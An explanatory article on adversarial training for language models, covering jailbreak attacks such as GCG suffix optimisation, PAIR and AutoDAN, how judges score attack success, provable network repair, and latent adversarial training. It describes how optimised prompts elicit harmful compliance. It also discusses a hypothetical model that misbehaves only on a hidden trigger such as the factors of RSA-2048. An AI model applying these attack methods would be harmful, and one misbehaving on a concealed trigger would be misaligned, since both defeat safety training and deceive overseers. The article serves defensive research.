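# Adversarial training in the embedding and activation space of language models: does it cover regions of failure or only more points?

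## How language models are attacked and retrained

Adversarial training is a way of making a machine-learning model harder to break. An adversary searches for inputs on which the model fails, and developers then train the model to behave properly on those inputs. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it mainly against jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model produce output it learned to refuse in safety training.

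The adversary usually writes text, but it can instead alter the vectors of numbers that the model computes from text, either where the text first becomes numbers (embedding space) or further inside the network (activation space). Altering vectors takes less computation than searching for text that makes the model fail, and it might also cover more failures. A vector can move a little in any direction, so every prompt sits inside a small region of nearby vectors. Training against the point in that region where the model fails worst might remove failures throughout the region, while training on one bad prompt may remove only that failure. Whether this happens, and whether the gain holds against attacks written as text, depends on how the model turns text into numbers.

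### From text to a next-token probability

A program called a tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of a few thousand numbers that is the same wherever the token occurs.

The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 32 of them in a typical model with seven billion parameters. Each layer computes a new vector for every position from the vectors at that position and earlier ones. Each new vector is called a hidden activation, or latent state. A prompt of fifty tokens therefore has fifty embeddings and, in a 32-layer model, 1,600 hidden activations. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, point out that the embeddings can be viewed as the network's first latent state. On that view, attacks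 on embeddings and attacks on activations differ mainly in how deep in the network the adversary intervenes.

From the last activation at the final position the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The chat program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, write the model as a map from a sequence of $n$ tokens to a distribution $p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n})$ over the next one. The probability of a whole response of $H$ tokens is then a product:

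$$p(x_{n+1:n+H} \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

An attacker can optimise this product. The attacker chooses an opening $x^{\star}$ that agrees to a harmful request, then searches for a prompt $x_{1:n}$ that makes this opening likely by minimising the loss $-\log p(x^{\star} \mid x_{1:n})$. Zou and colleagues found that targeting the opening is enough, because a model that has begun by agreeing tends to go on to comply.

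### Why gradients cannot choose the words

Every step from the embeddings to the final probabilities is differentiable, so calculus gives the exact rate at which the loss changes when any single number in an embedding changes. Together these rates form the gradient, and one backward pass through the network computes it for all the embeddings. An adversary who can edit embeddings can lower the loss by moving them in small steps against the gradient.

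An adversary who can only type text cannot follow the gradient in this way. The model looks up each token's embedding in a table, and a short step along the gradient from one of these embeddings will almost certainly produce a vector that matches no token and so cannot be typed. Casper and colleagues describe this obstacle as tokenization not being differentiable.

That leaves a search over whole tokens, and the space is enormous. Suppose the attacker may append 20 tokens to a request, each of them any of the 32,000 in the vocabulary. The number of possible suffixes is

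$$32{,}000^{20} \approx 1.3 \times 10^{90}$$

A machine that tried a billion of them every second would need about $4 \times 10^{73}$ years.

Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack that Zou and colleagues introduced, uses the gradient to estimate which single-token swaps are most likely to reduce the loss. It then runs the model on a sample of those swaps to measure the real loss, keeps the best one, and repeats. On the open chat model Vicuna, GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. In a comparison in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023), GCG was allowed about 256,000 queries per behaviour. That many queries take a great deal of computing but cover only a tiny fraction of the roughly $10^{90}$ possible suffixes, so a failed search is weak evidence that no harmful suffix exists.

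### Other attacks, and how researchers score them

GCG is one of a family of discrete attacks, which search for a harmful prompt made of real tokens. Its suffixes usually read as gibberish, but several other attacks produce fluent text. In PAIR, by Chao and colleagues, one language model writes a jailbreak, the target model answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacking model uses the score to revise its prompt. PAIR often needs fewer than twenty queries. *AutoDAN* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) starts from jailbreaks that people wrote and evolves them with a genetic algorithm, using a language model to vary the wording. People also attack by hand, either by pasting requests into jailbreak templates collected from the internet or by spreading the attack over several turns of conversation. In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024)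 gave experienced attackers a chat window and up to 30 minutes per attempt. About 92% of the successful jailbreaks on their main test set took more than one turn.

The standard measure for all of these is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains harmful output. To make the figures comparable between papers, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, released a test set of 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text only, and ran 18 attack methods against 33 models. For $N$ attack prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$ aimed at a behaviour $y$, their formula is

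$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f(x_i),\, y\big)$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's response and $c$ is a judge that returns 1 if the response exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. A clear attempt counts, even if the resulting computer code has errors, so that a weak model does not pass for a safe one.

An attack's measured success rate depends on the judge that decides which responses count as successes. Early work used a list of stock refusal phrases. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attack succeeded if the response contained nothing on the list, such as an apology or "I cannot". Mazeika and colleagues found that this kind of matching agreed with human labels only about 70% of the time, and that the success rate it measured could change by up to 30% depending on how long a response the researchers let the model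 write. They trained a language model as a judge instead, and it agreed with human labels 93.2% of the time.

That figure now looks optimistic for responses to attacks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit with 6,642 human labels on a subset of HarmBench requests, tested four judges, including HarmBench's, and found them on average only slightly better than chance. The sample was hard because it included only responses that another automatic judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded the plain refusals on which judges and people agree. Still, the human labellers rated only 1,437 of the 6,642 responses harmful. Automatic judges inflate success rates most for attacks that sample thousands of responses and keep the one the judge scores highest. Most of the numbers in this literature come from automatic judges, so a difference of a few points in success rate is weak grounds for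 ranking two defences.

### Finding a failure, training on it, searching again

A successful attack produces a counterexample, an input on which the model violates a stated requirement. The obvious repair is to add that input to the training data with a refusal as the correct response, retrain the model, and attack it again. Developers repeat this process at scale. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking agent by self-play and uses the agent's attacks in the adversarial training of its production models.

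The loop of attack and retraining reliably makes attacks harder, but a single round leaves many failures. In *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting* (2026), an attacking model writes prompts in the voices of different characters. After one round of retraining, the same attack succeeded on 33.7% of its goals against an IBM Granite model, down from 100%, and the average number of queries rose from 85 to 433. The attacks that still succeeded used prompts that the first round had not covered.

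The mathematical form of the loop comes from work on image classifiers. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta,\, x + \delta,\, y) \Big]$$

For each training input $x$ with correct output $y$, the adversary adds the perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $S$ that makes the loss $L$ as large as possible. The trainer then adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. For images, $S$ is typically a ball containing all perturbations up to a radius $\varepsilon$, which is small enough that a person would hardly notice the changes.

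If the trainer could solve the inner problem exactly, a small enough worst-case loss would mean that no perturbation in $S$ fools the model on that input. In practice, the adversary approximates the maximum with projected gradient descent. It starts at a point in the ball, often a random one, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and takes a short step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leaves the ball, the adversary projects back to the nearest point inside it. After some number of steps, it passes the final point to the trainer. The method works directly on pixels, embeddings and activations because they can all change by small amounts.

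To test the approximation, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of five images from each of their two datasets. The searches ended at many different points, but with very similar loss values and no extreme outliers. They conjectured that other gradient-based methods would not find much higher losses, but conceded that isolated points with far higher loss might exist where such a search cannot find them. This matters for any claim about regions because the min-max formula covers every point in $S$, while the algorithm visits only a handful. Only a proof over the whole region could rule out such points.

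Jailbreaks pose another problem for the formula, because $S$ no longer has an obvious boundary. Mazeika and colleagues contrast research on image perturbations, which deals with bounded changes that preserve an input's meaning, with attacks on language models, which may use any input. Training against small perturbations makes a model smoother, meaning that nearby inputs get similar outputs, while training against jailbreaks has to restrict what the model will output in response to any input.

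### R2D2: adversarial training on optimised suffixes

Mazeika and colleagues nevertheless built a version of the min-max loop for text, called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), with GCG as the inner adversary. GCG took about 20 minutes to produce one attack prompt on a seven-billion-parameter model, far too slow to run from scratch at every training step. R2D2 instead keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts throughout training. At each step it draws a few, improves them slightly against the current model, and trains the model on them. It periodically resets part of the pool to keep the prompts varied.

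The training loss has three parts. The first two use $f_\theta(t \mid x)$, the probability that the model gives to text $t$ after prompt $x$. The "away" loss, $-\log(1 - f_\theta(t_{\text{harmful}} \mid x))$, lowers the probability of the harmful opening that GCG was optimizing the prompt to elicit. The "toward" loss, $-\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}} \mid x)$, raises the probability of a fixed refusal. The third part is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, included to keep the model useful.

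Even with the shortcut, each adversarial example requires 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes, according to *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024). That is 513 forward passes for every gradient, nearly all of them used to test token swaps, because the gradient can only identify candidates. Perturbing embeddings instead of swapping tokens avoids this computation, which is a large part of why researchers turned to embeddings.

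Mazeika and colleagues ran the same attacks on the R2D2 model and on Zephyr 7B, a chat model built from the same base model but without the adversarial training.

| Attack at test time | Success on Zephyr 7B | Success on the R2D2 model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised suffix) | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| Human-written templates | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |

R2D2 clearly did more than memorise its 180 prompts. It resisted new suffixes optimised by GCG, as well as suffixes from other optimisers not used in its training, but it gained little robustness against PAIR. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains are smallest for attacks unlike the one used in training, and suggest that training may need several different attacks at once.

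In the same results, the R2D2 model complied with plain harmful requests 14.2% of the time, which is more often than when GCG added an optimised suffix. One plausible reading is that the model had learned to treat the gibberish suffix itself as a reason to refuse.

Xhonneux and colleagues found a similar dependence on phrasing. They gave the R2D2 model 40 harmless requests, such as a request for a story, phrased as short commands like the harmful requests in HarmBench. The model answered only 17. When they phrased requests as polite questions instead, it tended to answer both harmless and harmful ones.

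## What separates a repaired point, a searched region and a proved region

R2D2's training covered more than the prompts in its pool but far less than every jailbreak. Researchers who verify neural networks describe coverage more exactly. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) write a requirement as a set of inputs $R$ and a set of acceptable outputs $Y$. The network $f$ meets the requirement if $f(x)$ lies in $Y$ for every $x$ in $R$.

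Let the harm score $h(x)$ be positive when the network's output on $x$ is unacceptable, and zero or negative otherwise. The network meets the requirement if the largest value of $h$ in $R$ is at most zero. What developers know about that value depends on how they checked $R$.

- A repaired point is an input that was a counterexample before the repair and has $h(x) \le 0$ after it. Running the model once on that input confirms the repair, but the check covers no other input.
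- A searched region is a region in which an optimiser evaluated finitely many points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ and ended with $h(x_i) \le 0$ at all of them. Worse points may lie in between.
- A proved region is a region for which a sound calculation shows $h(x) \le 0$ at every point, including the infinitely many that nobody ran through the model.

Several of the repair methods below prove their result only for a finite list of points, so "provable" in a paper's title does not guarantee a proved region.

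### Search from below, proof from above

Search and proof approach the worst case from opposite sides:

$$\underbrace{\max_{i \le k} h(x_i)}_{\text{worst found by search}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\max_{x \in R} h(x)}_{\text{true worst case}} \;\le\; \underbrace{\overline{h}(R)}_{\text{bound from a sound abstraction}}$$

The left inequality holds because the search evaluates real points of $R$, so it cannot find a score above the true maximum. The bound on the right, $\overline{h}(R)$, is the highest score anywhere in an abstraction, a simple shape such as a box that contains every value the network can take on $R$. The abstraction is sound because it contains all of these values, even though it may well include others that the network never reaches.

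A positive left term proves that the region contains a failure, and a bound of zero or less on the right proves that it contains none. If the left term is negative and the right term is positive, neither is proved.

Boetius and colleagues use the term "falsifier" for a tool that only searches. Every counterexample it reports is real, but it may miss some. They class projected gradient descent, the standard inner loop of adversarial training, as a falsifier. A verifier also always finds a counterexample if one exists, so when it finds none, the region is safe. But verification is NP-hard in general, as *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) notes, so every known exact method can take exponentially long in the worst case.

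Adversarial training lowers the left-hand term by training the model on the worst points that a search found. Certified training lowers the right-hand term by computing the bound during training and adjusting the weights to reduce it. The true worst case can never exceed that bound, but the left-hand term can fall to any level without lowering the true worst case.

### A worked example with one neuron

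Take a network with a single input $z$ between −1 and 1 and the harm score

$$h(z) = 20\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(z - 0.9) - 1$$

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, returns its input if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. Up to $z = 0.9$ the neuron outputs 0 and the score stays at −1. Beyond 0.9 the score rises steeply, crossing zero at 0.95 and reaching 1 at $z = 1$, so one fortieth of the interval is unsafe.

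A gradient search that starts at $z = 0$ never moves, because the gradient there is exactly zero, so the worst score it can find is −1. Random restarts help because each has a 5% chance of landing above 0.9, where the gradient points towards the failure, but 20 restarts would all miss it 36% of the time. Restarts help much less in more dimensions. If a failure required ten separate inputs all to exceed 0.9, a random start would land in the right place about once in $10^{13}$ attempts.

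Interval arithmetic is the simplest abstraction. It pushes the whole interval through the network one operation at a time and keeps only the lowest and highest possible values. If $z$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, then $z - 0.9$ lies in $[-1.9, 0.1]$ and its ReLU lies in $[0, 0.1]$. Multiplying by 20 gives $[0, 2]$, and subtracting 1 gives $[-1, 1]$. The upper end is positive, so the calculation flags the region without needing a lucky starting point.

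Suppose a user reports the failure at $z = 0.97$, where the score is 0.4. The developer cuts the slope from 20 to 14, which lowers the score there to −0.02. This repairs the point, but every input above about 0.971 still fails. Cutting the slope to 9 instead brings the interval bound below zero, which proves the whole interval safe.

| Slope | Worst score found from $z = 0$ | True worst score | Interval bound | Inputs that fail |
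|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | −1 | 1 | 1 | above 0.95 |
| 14 | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | above about 0.971 |
| 9 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | none |

The search gives the same result in every row, so a developer who relied on it could not tell the safe network from the unsafe ones.

### Failures between the test points

Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) prove in *Certified Mechanistic Edits* that a large class of tests cannot replace a proof, however many tests are run and however closely they are spaced. They study whether a tester can ever confirm that editing a network has removed a skill from a whole region.

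Any finite set of test inputs leaves a gap somewhere between neighbouring values of the first coordinate. Three ReLU neurons can form a tent in that gap, a function that rises from zero to a peak and falls back, and is zero outside the gap. Adding the tent to a network that has truly lost the skill produces a network that gives the same answers at every test input but still has the skill on inputs where the tent is above zero. A tester who sees only the answers must therefore reach the same verdict on both networks. This holds even if the tester chooses each test based on earlier answers, as long as the procedure is deterministic. The theorem does not cover randomised testing or methods that read the network's weights.

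Uddin and colleagues built such a network. The skill appeared to be gone at all 40,401 grid points and 300 random inputs they tested, but an exact solver then found that it remained in a band 0.0006 wide, between grid points 0.002 apart.

A network built to fool a tester shows only that such failures are possible. To see how common they are, the same researchers looked for hidden survivors in ordinarily trained networks, testing 80 for each number of inputs. They found none in networks with two or three inputs and three in networks with four or five, each occupying less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. Users would almost never hit pockets that small by chance. An attacker who optimises might find them, although a flat area around a pocket would hide it from a gradient-based attacker as well as from a gradient-based tester.

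### When a sound bound is too high

In the one-neuron example the interval bound equalled the true maximum, but usually it is higher. Consider $g(z) = \mathrm{ReLU}(z) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ on the same interval. This function equals $|z|$, so it never exceeds 1. Each term can reach 1 separately, so interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and returns 2. Reaching 2 would require $z$ to be 1 in the first term and −1 in the second, but interval arithmetic treats the terms as independent even though they share an input. If the safety limit were 1.5, interval arithmetic would fail to prove the network safe, even though it is.

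A better abstraction keeps track of the shared input by making each bound a linear function of $z$. Over $[-1, 1]$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ is at most $(z + 1)/2$, and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)$ is at most $(1 - z)/2$. Adding these two bounds cancels $z$ and gives a bound of exactly 1. Many verifiers use such linear bounds. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* identifies the state of the art as α,β-CROWN, which propagates provable bounds for each neuron through the network.

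Splitting the region also works. On $[-1, 0]$ the first term is always 0, and on $[0, 1]$ the second is, so interval arithmetic returns 1 for each half and therefore for the whole. But the number of pieces grows quickly with dimension. Halving every side of a five-dimensional box produces 32 boxes, and doing the same around one token embedding of 4,096 numbers would produce about $10^{1233}$. Choosing carefully where to split, as practical verifiers do, reduces this growth but doesn't eliminate it.

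A looser abstraction can still be useful if it can be tightened where necessary. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (2019) merges neurons to make a smaller network that is easier to verify. If the smaller network fails on an input that the original handles correctly, the counterexample is spurious, and the method splits merged neurons until that counterexample disappears.

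In a deep network, each layer's bounds are computed from the previous layer's bounds, so their looseness tends to accumulate. A high bound is therefore poor evidence that a network is unsafe.

### Repairing points and regions by linear programming

Verification takes the weights as given, while repair has to find new weights for which $h(x) \le 0$ at every $x$ in $R$. The new weights should preferably be close to the old ones so that the network keeps its other abilities. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers repair when the changed weights can take only finitely many values. It places this problem in a complexity class for questions of the form "is there a choice that works in every case?" Most theorists believe this class is harder than NP.

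Practical methods restrict the repair until it becomes a linear programme, a problem in which every constraint is a linear inequality and which computers can solve in polynomial time. In the one-neuron example, suppose the developer may change only the slope $a$. Keeping the score at 0.97 at or below zero means $0.07a - 1 \le 0$, or $a \le 14.29$. A programme that looks for the smallest change from 20 would return 14.29. Because this change is only just large enough to repair the input 0.97, every input above 0.97 would still fail.

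Repairing an earlier layer is harder because a weight there, such as the 0.9 in the example, determines both where the neuron switches on and how high the score rises beyond that. Changing the weight changes the score smoothly in some places and abruptly in others, which no linear inequality can express. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) separates the two effects by using two copies of the network. A frozen copy determines which neurons are on, and an editable copy computes the values. The output is then a linear function of the weights in any one layer of the editable copy. The method finds the smallest change to a chosen layer that repairs every listed point, or proves that no such change to that layer exists.

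The same separation lets them repair a region. A ReLU network divides its input space into pieces and is linear on each one. The frozen copy keeps the borders of these pieces fixed during the repair. A linear function on an interval or polytope takes its largest value at a corner. In the example the pieces are $[-1, 0.9]$ and $[0.9, 1]$, so it's enough to require a safe score at −1, 0.9 and 1. The requirement at 1 gives $a \le 10$, which proves that the whole interval is safe.

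Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the point version on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with 727,626 parameters, using 752 photographs, most of which it misclassified. The least damaging repair took eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points, a loss called drawdown in this literature. Two runs of ordinary fine-tuning also fixed all 752 photographs, but they took between one and three hours and lowered accuracy by more than 13 points.

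Sotoudeh and Thakur used smaller networks for regions, because a region can contain an enormous number of linear pieces and their tools could list those pieces only for lines and planes. One experiment used a network from ACAS Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance controllers. The network has 13,350 parameters and maps five numbers that describe an encounter to one of five manoeuvres. They repaired ten two-dimensional slices of its input space in 21 seconds, and all 5,466 test points that had been correct stayed correct. Fine-tuning the original network on points sampled from the same slices increased its errors on those points from 3 to 181 and introduced errors on 650 of the 5,466 test points.

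Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, repair a network without the second copy. They first show why repairing only the corners is not enough in an ordinary network. In their small example, the output must stay between 0 and 0.4 for every input from 1.5 to 3. After a repair at the two corners, 1.5 and 3, the output is within limits at both, but it is 0.532 at an input of 2. The output bends between the corners, so its highest value is not at either one.

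They remove the bend with a linear programme that adjusts the weights so that each neuron is either on at every corner of the region or off at every corner, which makes the network linear throughout the region. A second programme then moves the outputs at the corners into the permitted range. Because the network is linear in the region, the outputs for all points between the corners also fall in that range. The running time is polynomial in the number of corners.

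On the ACAS Xu network, they compared region repair directly with point repair. They repaired 24 five-dimensional boxes that contained known violations as whole regions, which took 56 seconds. They also sampled 1,368 points from the same boxes and repaired those with Sotoudeh and Thakur's method, which took 848 seconds. The point-repaired network was correct at all 1,368 points but still violated the requirement elsewhere in the boxes. On 169,625 other inputs outside the boxes that had violated the safety rules, the region repair fixed all of them and the point repair fixed 92.58%. The point repair therefore carried over to most of these inputs, but it did not guarantee correctness on any of them.

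Tao and colleagues then divided the network's entire valid input space into 27,600 pieces and repaired them all in 102 seconds. The repaired controller provably satisfies its five safety rules. This result relies on the network having only five inputs. A five-dimensional box has 32 corners, and the number doubles with every added dimension.

The method can run in high-dimensional spaces if the region has few corners. Tao and colleagues used it on 784-pixel images of five foggy digits, repairing all blends of seven rotated copies of each digit. But seven corners span at most six dimensions, so each region covers very little of the 784-dimensional space around the image. On ResNet152 and VGG19, image classifiers with 60 and 144 million parameters, they repaired 50 individual images and no regions.

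A repair that is guaranteed on specific points can also do almost nothing for other inputs. As a baseline, Tao and colleagues stored 100 foggy digits in a lookup table that overrides the network's answer. This takes less than a second and is perfect on those 100 digits, but it improves accuracy on other foggy digits by 0%. REASSURE, the method from Fu and Li's *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), also improved it by 0%. REASSURE attaches a small patch network to each faulty linear piece and leaves the other pieces unchanged. Repairing 500 pieces enlarged one digit classifier from 150,210 parameters to about 318 million. Tao and colleagues also dispute the soundness claimed in the paper's title, because when two points in the same piece have conflicting requirements, the tool returns an incorrect network without reporting the conflict.

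### Repairing a region through its bounds

Listing corners or linear pieces is infeasible for a box in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation* (Tao and Thakur, 2024) avoids this by working directly on the right-hand side of the inequality. An ordinary verifier computes $\overline{h}(R)$ for fixed weights, whereas the paper's method, PREPARED, writes the bound as linear inequalities in which the new weights are unknowns.

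In the one-neuron example, the ReLU's output lies between 0 and 0.1. For any slope $a$, the product of slope and output is at most any number $v$ that satisfies $v \ge 0$ and $v \ge 0.1a$. Requiring $v - 1 \le 0$ then makes the interval safe, and the slope closest to 20 that allows this is again 10. This method needs only a lower and an upper limit for each neuron, not the corners, so the size of the programme grows polynomially with the network.

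To keep the problem linear, PREPARED edits the weights of one layer and only the additive constants, or biases, of the layers after it. It can leave all earlier layers unchanged, which lets it scale to larger models. The method is incomplete because the inequalities are sufficient for safety but not necessary, so the programme can fail even when a good repair exists.

On benchmark problems from a yearly competition for verification tools, PREPARED repaired all 423 cases in which a network violated a single property, each within 45 seconds. Tao and Thakur compared it with a loop that repeatedly edits the network and checks it with a verifier, under a ten-minute limit. The loop succeeded on 185 of the cases when it used DL2, an earlier training method, and on 117 when it used the corner-based method of Tao and colleagues. PREPARED also solved 62 of 66 harder problems in which the network had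 to satisfy all its properties at once.

They also repaired an image classifier with 17.2 million parameters on 50 foggy photographs and on every image whose pixel values each differ from one of those photographs by at most half a brightness step out of 255. This took 88 seconds and reduced accuracy on ordinary images from 79.24% to 75.25%. Certified training, continued until a verifier confirmed all 50 regions, took as little as 15 seconds but left accuracy at about 57%. The regions were tiny, so lowering the right-hand term can noticeably reduce accuracy even when the guarantees are modest. The repair method also worked on a 12-layer BERT model that classifies sentence sentiment, an early step towards certificates for text.

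Tao and Thakur stress that certified training does not by itself produce a proved region. It adds the bound to the training loss, where it is traded off against accuracy, so training does not guarantee a bound below zero on every example. A developer has to run the verifier afterwards and may find that some regions fail. In *Art*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2019) object to leaving verification until after training and aim for networks that are correct by construction. Their abstraction refinement-guided training uses an abstraction's bound as a training signal and splits input regions where the bound is too loose. If the bound reaches the safe range on every piece, the pieces together form a proved region.

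More recent work has extended provable repair to larger models, with narrower guarantees. *Provable Repair of Vision Transformers* (Nawas, Tao and Thakur) guarantees correct classification for a finite set of images, so it repairs points. *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025) places hard constraints on a network's gradients, where earlier editing methods constrained only its outputs. Its experiments included the language models Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but the constraints there applied to integrated gradients, which attribute a prediction to parts of the input, and do not limit what text the model will write.

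### Whether search and repair ever finish

Developers of language models use none of these programmes and rely instead on a loop of attack and retraining. Boetius and colleagues studied whether an idealised version of this loop, counterexample-guided repair, must stop after finitely many rounds. In their version, a verifier returns the worst counterexample in each round, and each repair makes the model satisfy the requirement at every counterexample collected so far. If the loop stops, the region is proved, because the verifier has found no remaining counterexamples.

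The repair loop always stops for linear models on a polytope, because there is always a worst counterexample at a corner and there are finitely many corners. The same reasoning covers a single ReLU neuron on a box. This reasoning fails for whole neural networks, where the worst point may lie anywhere inside the region and may move after every repair. It is an open question whether the loop must stop for networks with bounded inputs. For unbounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues constructed a network on which the loop can run forever.

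They also showed with a simple example that the choice of counterexample matters. The model is $f(x) = \theta - x$ for $x$ between 0 and 1. Its output must never be negative, so $\theta$ has to be at least 1, and each repair makes $\theta$ as small as the known counterexamples allow. Suppose $\theta$ starts at 0 and the verifier can report any counterexample. It might report $x = 1/6$, then $1/4$, then $3/10$, and so on in shrinking steps towards $1/2$. Each counterexample is new and each repair fixes it, but $\theta$ never passes $1/2$, so the output stays negative on the upper half of the interval however long the loop runs. If the verifier had reported $x = 1$ first, one repair would have been enough.

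The experiments went better than the theory suggested. Loops with arbitrary counterexamples did finish, and on the larger test networks they usually finished sooner, because finding the worst counterexample took more time than it saved. Gradient search was even faster, finding counterexamples on a digit classifier about ten times as quickly as the verifier. Boetius and colleagues therefore ran gradient search until it found no more counterexamples, and only then called the verifier. The verifier often found more, and the network needed several further repairs. So even in a small image classifier, a region could still contain failures after gradient search stopped finding them.

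Adversarial training of a language model resembles this loop without the verifier. Its repairs are also weaker, because gradient descent lowers the loss on known failures without guaranteeing that it fixes any of them. When the attack stops succeeding, the developers have a searched region, and its value depends on how good the search was.

### What a proof leaves open

A proof shows only that a network meets its specification, which may be wrong. *Spec2Weights* (2026), which certifies small networks that language models write, points out that a network implementing an outdated tax schedule can be certified as easily as one implementing the current schedule. Engineers can write the rules for collision avoidance as inequalities, but Tao and Thakur say that defining the safety property for chatbots may be difficult or impossible. Even if one proved that a model gives low probability to a particular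 harmful opening throughout a region, the model might still comply with a harmful request using different words. If the specification relied on an automatic judge, a proof would show only that the judge approves of the responses, and such judges are often wrong about difficult ones.

The choice of region matters just as much. The one-neuron network with slope 9 is safe on $[-1, 1]$ and fails at every input above 1.011. Uddin and colleagues measure this margin as a certified radius, the largest distance the sides of a region can move outwards before the claim stops holding. They also note that proving a claim for each of several regions proves it for their union. Larger regions are more useful but generally harder to prove. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) deals with controllers that meet new obstacles after deployment.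 It repairs only a box around each obstacle and treats the size of that box as a trade-off against computing time. For a language model, a region of embeddings or activations may also contain no real prompts.

A repair can make inputs outside the repaired region unsafe. When Tao and colleagues repaired 24 boxes of the collision-avoidance network, they tested almost 284 million previously safe inputs outside those boxes, and 0.60% of them, about 1.7 million, became unsafe. The repair of the whole input space avoids this problem because no inputs lie outside the repaired region.

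Most proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Uddin and colleagues put the rounding error for their small models at about $10^{-13}$ and recommend proving each claim with a margin larger than the error. In the one-neuron example, the linear programmes return a slope of 10, which leaves no margin because the score at $z = 1$ is exactly zero and a rounding error could make it positive. A slope of 9 leaves a margin of 0.1. Rounding the weights themselves is a bigger change. According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, repair tools search over continuous weights and round afterwards, so a careful developer would repeat the proof on the rounded network.

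## Why search internal states, and which prompts that search includes

Researchers proposed searching a model's internal states because they worried about prompts that no adversary could write. A model might behave well on every input its developers can test but misbehave on one that appears only after release. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, suggested making the adversary's task easier by letting it describe a situation in which the model misbehaves, without producing the full input. Evan Hubinger developed this suggestion in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019). In *Latent Adversarial Training*, Jermyn (2022) replaced the description with a direct edit to the model's activations.

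Gradients make it easy to find edits to a model's embeddings or activations that cause it to fail. It is harder to say whether training against these edits protects the model from real prompts, because an edit can produce activations that no prompt produces, and limiting the edits can exclude activations that some prompts do produce.

### Prompts that no adversary can write

Hubinger shows how little ordinary testing guarantees. Suppose a model behaves acceptably on $N$ test inputs and then receives $n$ more from the same distribution. If every failure rate was equally likely before the test, the probability of at least one failure after release is

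$$1 - \frac{N+1}{N+n+1} = \frac{n}{N+n+1}$$

If a model passes a million tests without a failure and is then used a billion times, the chance of at least one failure is 99.9%. This calculation relies on an assumption about failure rates that Hubinger calls conservative, and a real model may well do better. But it also assumes that later inputs resemble the tests, and people who write jailbreaks look for inputs that don't.

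An adversary that searches for the worst input avoids this problem only if it can construct that input. Christiano's counterexample is a model that misbehaves only when its prompt contains the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring contest. Checking a pair of factors takes one multiplication, but nobody has published the factors. Even an adversary that understood the model perfectly couldn't write the prompt, though anyone could once the factors became public. Hubinger extends the example to any trigger that is easier to recognise than to produce.

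Under Christiano's proposal the adversary could submit the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Christiano set two requirements for pseudo-inputs: a model should be able to behave acceptably on all of them without great difficulty, and an adversary should easily find a bad one if any exists. Some descriptions have to be off limits, such as "inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone", because no model could pass. Hubinger prefers to weight descriptions by how likely they are to come true. For any description $D$,

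$$P(\text{failure}) \;\ge\; P(D)\, P(\text{failure} \mid D)$$

so an adversary gains little from describing situations that will almost never arise.

The approach still requires estimating the last term, which means predicting how the model would behave on inputs that nobody can write. Hubinger concludes that this requires tools for understanding the model's internal workings, and thinks the approach is unlikely to succeed without them.

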